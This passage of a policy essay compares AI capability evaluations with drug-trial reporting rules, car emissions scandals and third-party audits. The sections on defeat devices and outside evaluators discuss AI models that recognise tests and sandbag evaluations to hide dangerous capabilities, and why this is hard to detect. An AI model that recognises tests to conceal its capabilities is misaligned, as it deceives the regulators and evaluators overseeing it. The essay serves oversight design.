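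The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day. By 2021 it had collected nothing, though Narayan and colleagues cite an estimate that it could have collected $19 billion. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists eight formal notices of noncompliance, the first from April 2021, and no fines. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

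TranspariMED blames the way Congress wrote the law. To find out whether the law covers a trial, FDA staff have to search that trial's files, which takes too long for thousands of trials. In its March letters, the FDA avoided the problem by asking everyone who had probably broken the law to check for themselves. TranspariMED had suggested this approach and expects it to bring in hundreds of results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would rather the agency "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines.

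Some evidence suggests that the FDA wouldn't have to fine many people. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which petitioned the agency to start issuing fines, says the few notices the FDA has sent were highly successful in getting results posted. The FDA's page shows a response letter for six of the eight notices. The agency rejected the petition's request for fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary warnings it sends before a formal notice, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

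Companies are better at completing studies and publishing the results when the FDA asks for a particular study as part of an approval. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA requires, or companies promise, when it approves a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results, plausibly because the FDA knows which study to expect and which company is responsible for it.

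### Checklists and switched outcomes

CONSORT, first published in 1996 and last revised in 2025, is a checklist of what an article about a randomised trial should contain. The checklist includes the primary and secondary outcomes, any changes to them after the trial began, and a diagram showing how many patients entered, dropped out and were counted at the end. Under the 2025 version, researchers should also state where readers can find the protocol, the analysis plan and the data.

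Trial articles became more complete. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 5 of 30 articles from before 2000 included a patient diagram, compared with 14 of 25 from afterwards. Twenty-three of the earlier articles clearly named a primary outcome, as did all 25 of the later ones.

But an article can clearly name a primary outcome that isn't the one the trial specified in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for this in five leading journals that endorse CONSORT. They compared the outcomes in each new trial article with those in the trial's registry entry or protocol, and wrote to the journal about any mismatch. They did this as the articles came out, partly to see how editors and authors would respond.

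Researchers examined 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016 and found that 58 needed a correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that 354 planned outcomes were missing from the articles and 357 new ones were added without explanation, an average of more than five of each per trial. These totals don't distinguish primary outcomes from secondary ones, so many of the changes may have been harmless. But the trials appeared in some of the most prestigious journals in medicine, which had publicly committed to correct reporting, and in most cases anyone with the protocol could have found the mismatch.

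A checklist therefore improves what people report, but somebody still has to compare the report with the plan. The same is probably true of the STREAM standard in AI.

### Releasing the full reports

For each trial, a company writes regulators a clinical study report, often thousands of pages long, that includes the protocol and detailed results. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing these reports for newly assessed drugs, with personal and commercially confidential details removed. It suspended the programme in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023.

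The reports let outsiders do some work that previously only regulators could do. In 2014, before the programme started, independent reviewers who had spent years obtaining the full reports on the flu drug Tamiflu concluded that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day. Governments had stockpiled the drug partly to keep people out of hospital, but the reviewers found no good evidence that it did so. Few people have time to read thousands of pages about one drug, however. A regulator can also stop publishing when it has other priorities, as happened during the programme's five-year interruption.

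The FDA has been slower to open its files, though this is changing. It now publishes its complete response letters, which tell a company why the agency won't approve a drug in its present form. The lawyer Eva Temkin argued at a conference in June 2026 that publishing these letters for unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations (RAPS, *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*). The FDA also plans to disclose more, including inspection records (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*).

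### Did the journals become more honest?

Turner repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes in the table measure the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, so that trials using different symptom scales can be compared.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Typical number of patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
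| Negative trials published as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reporting improved greatly, although companies still accurately published fewer than half of the negative trials, compared with all of the positive ones. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013.

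Eight of the newer group's 15 negative trials were not properly reported. Six were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared in a single article that pooled their results and did not use the planned method to handle patients who dropped out. The article led with the pooled result, which was statistically significant. The disappointing results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section. With the planned method, the pooled result would not have been significant.

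Registration seems to have prevented only the first of these problems, trials going unpublished. According to the trial list in the 2022 paper, 22 of the 30 trials had a public registry number, and companies published all 22. The six unpublished trials were among the eight without a number. Both desvenlafaxine trials in the pooled article had numbers, but the company still changed the analysis. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the unregistered trials probably tended to be older, and the six unpublished trials tested only two drugs between them.

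Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role in the overall improvement, but they accept that it might have happened anyway, since antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and a great deal of bad publicity. The 30 newer trials in their sample may also represent only about four independent decisions, because a company tends to have one publication policy for all its trials of a drug.

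Meanwhile, the FDA has come to rely on fewer trials per drug, and better reporting of each trial doesn't make up for the lack of a second one. Narayan and colleagues found that 59% of the new drugs approved in 2016 were supported by at least three trials, while 69% of those approved in 2024 were supported by only one. By the arithmetic used for vilazodone, a useless drug would pass a single trial about once in 40 attempts, but would pass two out of two only about once in 1,600.

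### How far the comparison with AI goes

The FDA had a fairly accurate picture of antidepressants before any of these reforms began. It received the trial plans in advance and all the results afterwards, and could check the results against the patients' data. The reforms were meant to give doctors some of this information, and after 20 years they have partly succeeded. A regulator that has only an AI developer's published report is in the same position as those doctors. California's officials are mostly in that position too. The EU's AI Office sees more, but the developer still writes its Model Report after seeing the results.

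Congress gave the FDA a public list of trials to check and the power to impose large fines, yet roughly a fifth to a third of the results are still missing. An AI law with a $1 million maximum fine and no list of tests gives its regulator weaker enforcement tools. If lawmakers require such a list, they should define the tests it covers so simply that an official or a computer program can immediately tell which results are overdue.

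Drug trials are relatively hard to hide, partly for reasons that don't apply to AI evaluations. A trial with 440 patients takes many months and involves hospitals, doctors and an ethics committee, so hundreds of people know about it. A model can attempt a hacking task for about $10 with nobody outside the team watching. A developer could privately run several versions of a test and, the next day, announce a plan to run whichever version gave the best result. Advance registration of AI evaluations would need some way to detect this, which trial registries have mostly not needed.

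Drug trials also have a fixed design. The drug tested is the same one that is later sold, and researchers who change the dose halfway through usually weaken their study. A good evaluator of an AI model, however, may have to change the prompts and tools repeatedly. A rule that fixed every detail in advance would prevent some selective reporting, but it would also stop honest testers from repairing a scaffold that didn't work.

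The most important difference between drug trials and capability evaluations is which result the company wants. A drug company has to show that its product works. If it runs a sloppy trial, in which patients forget their pills and nurses record symptoms badly, the drug will probably look no better than placebo and the company may have nothing to sell. A sloppy test for a dangerous capability instead helps the AI developer, and registering the test in advance wouldn't change that. The increase in null results in the heart trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed was a sign that reporting had become more honest, but the same increase in tests for weapons capabilities might only mean that developers were trying less hard to find them.

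## What emissions testing scandals showed

Like an AI developer testing for a dangerous capability, a carmaker hopes its emissions test will find as little as possible. For decades, carmakers have found ways to get low readings, some legal and some criminal.

### How a car gets approved

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it must submit a prototype to a national authority for "type approval". According to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024), the prototype must meet more than 70 safety, environmental and technical requirements. For the emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The maker then issues a certificate for each new car of that type, stating emissions based on the laboratory tests.

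The United States has a similar system. The main American test covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. The carmaker sends its results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies each group of vehicles for each model year. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen later agreed with the Department of Justice, the carmaker must also describe and justify any feature that changes how the emission controls work. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, is a defeat device, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

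Regulators publish the pattern of speeds used in an emissions test so that anyone can repeat the test and compare cars fairly. But Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that a maker that knows the exact test conditions can also build a car that behaves differently under them.

### Lower emissions on paper

In 2009 the EU set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars, with penalties for makers that exceeded them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then began to fall by about 3% a year. The industry met its 2015 target two years early.

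The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with the fuel that drivers actually used. Its *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) found that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. The last update in the series (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) used data on about 1.3 million cars from eight countries and put the gap at 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Between those years, official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while emissions on the road fell only from about 182 to 163.

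Much of the data came from drivers who chose to record their fuel use on a website, and they may not be typical. But that can't easily explain why the gap grew, unless the kind of driver using the site changed. A German survey designed to represent the whole population gave similar results.

Carmakers had several ways to get a low emissions figure. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers set to imitate the resistance it would meet on a road. The makers supplied the figures for this resistance, and independent testers measured higher ones. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road results to these figures. Another attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test itself. Because the estimates come from different studies, they can't necessarily be added together.

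The test conditions were also lenient. Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists gentle acceleration, unusually light test cars and a "cold start" at 85°F (29°C). Testers left the air conditioning off. The gap between test and real-world fuel economy tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were fitting each new design to the test.

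Most of this was apparently legal, so a regulator who checked each result against the rules would often have found nothing wrong. Drivers still paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied. Tietge and colleagues add that the system penalised carmakers that reported realistic values, because their competitors could meet the same targets more cheaply.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers may have run out of loopholes or become more cautious under public scrutiny. They had also already met their target, and the next one was years away. The gap grew outside Europe too, but ICCT (2017) found smaller increases in the United States and Japan, so its size depends on more than the cars themselves.

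Carmakers at least had to work for their low numbers, whereas an AI developer can get one by stopping early.

### The truck engines of 1998

The EPA had known since the 1990s that software could recognise a test. In 1997 it tested a truck engine and found it much dirtier in highway driving than in the official 20-minute test. The following year, seven companies that made 95% of America's heavy diesel engines settled charges over an estimated 1.3 million engines. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes software that turned down the pollution controls on the highway, where emissions of nitrogen oxides were up to three times the limit.

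An EPA official quoted in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015) said the truck engines' computers sensed timing, speed and temperature, and kept emissions low only in conditions similar to the test. The engine makers denied doing anything illegal. They also said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*.

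The settlement made these companies pass extra tests so they couldn't replace one defeat device with another. Between 1995 and 1998, General Motors, Ford and Honda had also settled cases over defeat devices in cars. Yet when Volkswagen began designing a new diesel car for the American market in 2006, it could still count on the EPA and California to use standard tests with published speed patterns.

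### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

American limits on nitrogen oxides were about to become much stricter. Volkswagen's managers realised they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. Cutting nitrogen oxides can produce more soot, which wears out the car's filter. Larger engines can use a urea solution instead, but a bigger tank of it leaves less room in the trunk. Volkswagen therefore used software that applied the full emissions controls only when it detected a test. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

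Contag and colleagues worked out how the software recognised tests. They studied the code from the engine's computer, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. They found that it used several signals:

- **Conditions at the start.** The coolant, fuel and oil had to be between −50°C and 140°C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical at an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Nearly every journey meets these conditions.
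- **Time and distance.** The software compared how far the car had travelled at each moment with upper and lower limits drawn around known test cycles. Once the car had strayed outside all of them, the software ruled out a test. Early versions had no such profiles, and later ones had up to ten.
- **Steering.** Nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. In later versions, some of the profiles also ruled out a test if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second.

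Volkswagen's software originally kept the car running cleanly until something ruled out a test. This was the safer default for Volkswagen, because high emissions in a laboratory might expose the company, while low emissions on an ordinary journey wouldn't.

In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode when it detected a test, and they turned on the steering check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen then installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

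Contag and colleagues wrote a program to look for the device in other versions of the code, and found a possible match in 406 of 926. They had collected whatever versions they could get, so this doesn't show what share of cars had an active device. They also found a simpler device, based on a timer, in a Fiat. In both cases they found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had created the device and the carmaker had enabled it.

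### Road tests in California

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on certain roads. ICCT wanted to know whether the same was true in America, so it hired a team at West Virginia University. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers at the state's laboratory. West Virginia University's news service later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two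 cars with high emissions were Volkswagens.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides on rollers |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | Not tested |

A high reading on the road didn't prove that anyone had cheated. The United States had no road standard for cars, and Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three to four times the laboratory level wouldn't have been surprising. Most of the Volkswagens' readings were far higher. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, and the third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most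 of the routes. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions about fraud and warned against generalising from three cars.

California's regulator, working with the EPA, then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. For more than a year, employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that they knew didn't address the real cause. The regulators asked more specific questions and ran further tests of their own, but Volkswagen began to admit the truth only after they threatened not to approve its 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

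Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024) reports that Volkswagen had fitted the software to 11 million cars worldwide.

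Outsiders found the discrepancy, but only a regulator with the power to keep the next year's cars off the market could get an explanation. California's AI law does not let state officials keep a new model off the market.

Other companies' diesel cars also exceeded emissions limits. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% of them exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article. Most of those makers were open about what their software did and said it fell under legal exemptions, such as the one for protecting the engine. Some of these claims may have been valid, but an exemption that applies during most ordinary driving defeats the purpose of the limit.

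### What regulators changed

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it would add checks for defeat devices to its testing (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Carmakers don't know exactly what these checks involve, so they can't easily program a car to recognise them.

The EU made several changes:

| Reform | What it makes harder | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A new laboratory cycle, compulsory for new models from 2017 | Exploiting gentle driving and loose tolerances | The pattern of speeds is still public |
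| Road tests of nitrogen oxides with portable instruments, for most new cars from 2019 | Recognising a test by its speed pattern or a still steering wheel | The rules limit the speeds, temperatures and altitudes that count |
| Checks on newly built cars and cars already in use | Submitting a specially prepared car | National authorities don't always carry them out |
| Commission powers to test cars, order recalls and fine makers | Relying on a lenient national authority | The Commission can test only a small share of models |
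| Fuel meters in all new cars from 2021 | Hiding a gap in fuel use | They don't measure nitrogen oxides |

The road tests have probably done the most to reduce nitrogen oxides, and roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from newer diesels. The EU introduced the tests gradually, at first allowing cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

The checks on cars have been less reliable. The European Court of Auditors visited three countries and found that the authorities in two of them hadn't carried out the required checks on manufacturers. Regulators also didn't plan to start verifying the CO2 emissions of cars already in use until 2024, nine years after the scandal.

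Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to fine a carmaker up to €30,000 for each non-compliant car. For as many cars as Volkswagen's scandal involved in America, the maximum would be nearly €18 billion. A fine that grows with the number of products is much harder to treat as a business expense than one capped at $1 million, as California's is for AI developers.

The fuel meters are the most interesting reform for a regulator of AI because they record actual use instead of relying on a test. The Commission's first results, published in March 2024, showed that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel on the road than in the new laboratory test, and diesels about 18% more. ICCT (2015) had predicted that the new cycle would cut the old gap roughly in half, which was about right, but also warned that the cycle might contain new loopholes. That warning may have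 been right too, since a later ICCT study of German drivers found that the gap for cars that don't plug in grew from about 8% for 2018 models to 14% for 2022 models.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel, did much worse. Their real emissions were about 250% above the official figure, according to the auditors' findings in the European Business Review. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated in 2025 that hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times the official level. The gap comes mainly from the official figure's assumption that people drive mostly on battery power, rather than from how the car behaves in the laboratory. Many drivers rarely charge the battery. Without data from real use, regulators would have had little reason to question this assumption. In 2025 the EU began to reduce the share of electric driving it assumes.

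An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way. If a developer correctly measures what a model can do for an amateur, but attackers turn out to be professionals with better tools, the error is in the assumption about users, not the test.

### When carmakers wanted high numbers

In 2018 the Commission discovered that some carmakers were trying to make their cars' CO2 emissions look higher than they were. The values they declared under the new test cycle were on average about 4.5% higher than the ones they had measured, and in some cases 13% higher. There were also signs that some makers had started tests with a flat battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or had switched off the feature that stops the engine when the car is stationary.

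Carmakers had a good reason to declare high emissions in 2021. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from that year's emissions, measured on the new test cycle, so a higher starting point would make the later targets easier to meet. Suppose a maker's cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre and it has to cut emissions by 15%, to 85 grams. If it declares 104.5 grams at the start, it only has to reach about 89 grams, a real cut of 11%. The EU responded by basing the calculation on measured values instead of declared ones.

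The same companies had spent years pushing the same figure down. So a regulator can't assume that a test result is always biased in one direction, because the direction depends on how the rules use the result. An AI developer that clears a new model by comparing it with an older one benefits from a high score for the older model, which makes the new model look like a smaller advance. If a developer suddenly puts more effort into testing an old model than a new one, the regulator should ask why.

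### Defeat devices and models that recognise tests

Some AI models can now often tell when they are being tested. A model that used this ability to hide a dangerous capability would resemble Volkswagen's cars, because both would rely on features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, such as a steering wheel that never turns for the cars or a scenario that looks artificial for the model. Repeating the test wouldn't expose either of them, and even an honest laboratory could have put a Volkswagen through the standard cycle a hundred times and passed it every time.

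The comparison is closest if a developer deliberately trains a model to fail capability evaluations. Even then, the developer would have an easier job than Volkswagen. A car that stayed in test mode wore out its parts, so the software had to leave that mode on the road. A model that always gave poor answers about pathogens would lose its developer few customers, so it wouldn't need to recognise tests at all. The same isn't true of hacking, because customers pay for closely related skills.

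A model might also learn to underperform on evaluations without anyone intending it. People at Volkswagen designed the defeat device, argued about it and covered it up, which left witnesses and emails for prosecutors. If a model acquired the behaviour in training, its developer might have no deliberate wrongdoing to confess. Fines can deter a company from building a defeat device, but they can deter a developer from overlooking this behaviour only if the law also requires developers to check for it.

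Contag and colleagues could also find the exact rule about the steering wheel in Volkswagen's code, and once they knew what the device looked like, a program could search for it in hundreds of other versions. A language model has no separate piece of code for recognising tests. Whatever it has learned is spread across billions of numbers, and the tools for finding it there are still unreliable. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes Kirill Levchenko, who helped analyse the code, as saying that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". But even in cars, road tests first revealed the problem, and the code then explained their results.

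Road tests worked because a car produces nitrogen oxides on every journey, and anyone with the right instrument can measure them, so the West Virginia team needed no help from Volkswagen. A dangerous capability doesn't leave such a trace in ordinary use, because most people never ask a model for help with a weapon, and those who succeed won't report it. A developer can search its records for attempted misuse, but they only show what people asked the model to do. To find out what else it could have done, somebody has to set it a task, which is another test that the model might detect.

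## Whether outside evaluators solve the problem

Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test an AI model before its release, and what they can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them. By contrast, engineers at West Virginia University needed only three cars and some portable instruments to reveal Volkswagen's excess emissions.

### What an outsider can check

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Some sceptics thought this was hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim using only public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend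 since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The researchers also worked out why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some testers had used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, and that version was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

Public evidence couldn't settle the claim about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software, so the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Someone with access could have tested the claim much better by running Mythos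 Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

Many of the scores in the index came from the developers' own reports. A reviewer with only public evidence can catch a misleading comparison, as Epoch AI did, but cannot know about runs the developer never published.

Once a model is on sale, anyone can run new tests on it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards may hide what the model can do, and that limits on requests may leave too few attempts for a meaningful result. The tests also come too late to influence the release.

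A developer can solve some of these problems by giving evaluators early access to a version of the model without safeguards. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the British institute needs: a version that doesn't refuse, the version the public will get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. Evaluators who can also read the model's reasoning have a better chance of telling a refusal from a lack of ability.

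All of this except the fine-tuning is still "black-box" access, in which evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. With "grey-box" access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access lets them examine and modify everything in the model, including by training it further, so they can use the methods that work best against sandbagging.

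Outside evaluators need time as much as access. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for internal teams. Modern models also take more work to test than earlier ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions. An agent that works for hours needs tools and a scaffold, which an outsider may have to build from scratch.

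An outside evaluation provides less evidence if it is rushed or copies the developer's methods. In the earlier example, an honestly reported negative result from a good test left a 4% probability that the model had the dangerous capability. Suppose an outside evaluator then runs a rushed test with 50% sensitivity and also finds nothing. If the two tests miss the capability independently, the probability falls to about 2%. But if the evaluator borrows the developer's prompts and scaffold, and so makes the same mistakes, the probability stays at about 4%.

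However good these tests are, they don't show what the developer did before the evaluators arrived. To find that out, an auditor needs to see internal records and talk to staff. The auditor can then rerun some of the developer's tests and compare the published results with the logs to see what the developer left out.

Developers have good reason to be careful about access. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack, and Charnock and colleagues note that next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. They think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to identify the security risks of each type of access.

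### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026. The estimates for every level except the first depend on companies and others investing in the necessary methods.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | When feasible |
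|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, several months or more | Grey-box access; samples of test logs; computing records; staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; careless practices | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
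| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

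They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the shortage of methods and qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor has less reason than the developer to want a negative result, but the sensitivity of the evaluation is still unknown. AAL-2 would help a regulator much more, because the auditor can catch selective reporting, use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the tested model is the one customers are using.

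An accurate audit of one product can also mislead regulators about the company as a whole. If the auditor examines only the best-known model, a clean result provides no information about a riskier one that only employees use.

Auditors who know which records should exist can also draw conclusions when a company doesn't disclose them, which a regulator reading a published report often can't do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditing standards in other fields already allow.

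### What companies do with the findings

Finding a danger helps only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

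The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to say publicly that the finding had prompted it.

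Policymakers did little more. The researchers documented some policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of dangers that companies ignored, because a study of public documents can't detect a fix made privately or announced without crediting the evaluator. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a new filter may help people get around it. The sample probably also omits some successes of outside testing, because an evaluator who privately reports a problem before release, and sees the developer fix it, may never publish the finding. On the other hand, a public response doesn't prove that the fix worked.

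Even if companies fixed half of the 154 problems without announcing it, 77 of the 179 (43%) would remain, and a regulator who sees only public documents couldn't tell which ones had been fixed. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up would make companies' responses more consistent.

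The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is harsher, arguing that evaluators do harm because they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. It argues for caution by default because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction but disagree about almost everything else. If outsiders have to demonstrate a danger before anyone stops a release, a weak test favours the company. This is a good objection to any rule that lets a release proceed because an evaluator failed to find a danger. The objection is weaker when the developer has to justify the release and the evaluator's job is to challenge that justification.

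### Who pays and who chooses

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public model reports to the organisation that ran it and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' reports, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments.

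Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may depend on it in other ways. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A developer that could hire five evaluators and publish only the most reassuring report would have the same advantage as one that tried five test setups and published only the most reassuring result.

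The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to hire a private firm for a yearly audit. Auditors needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

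Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe a randomised experiment that they ran with the state's regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories, 240 kept the old system. The other 233 got a new one:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
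- Independent engineers repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits, usually within days.
- In the second year, payment depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. An implausible number of readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

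| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the factories assigned to them than about the ones that had hired them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections, but preliminary results showed no significant effect on pollution.

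In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

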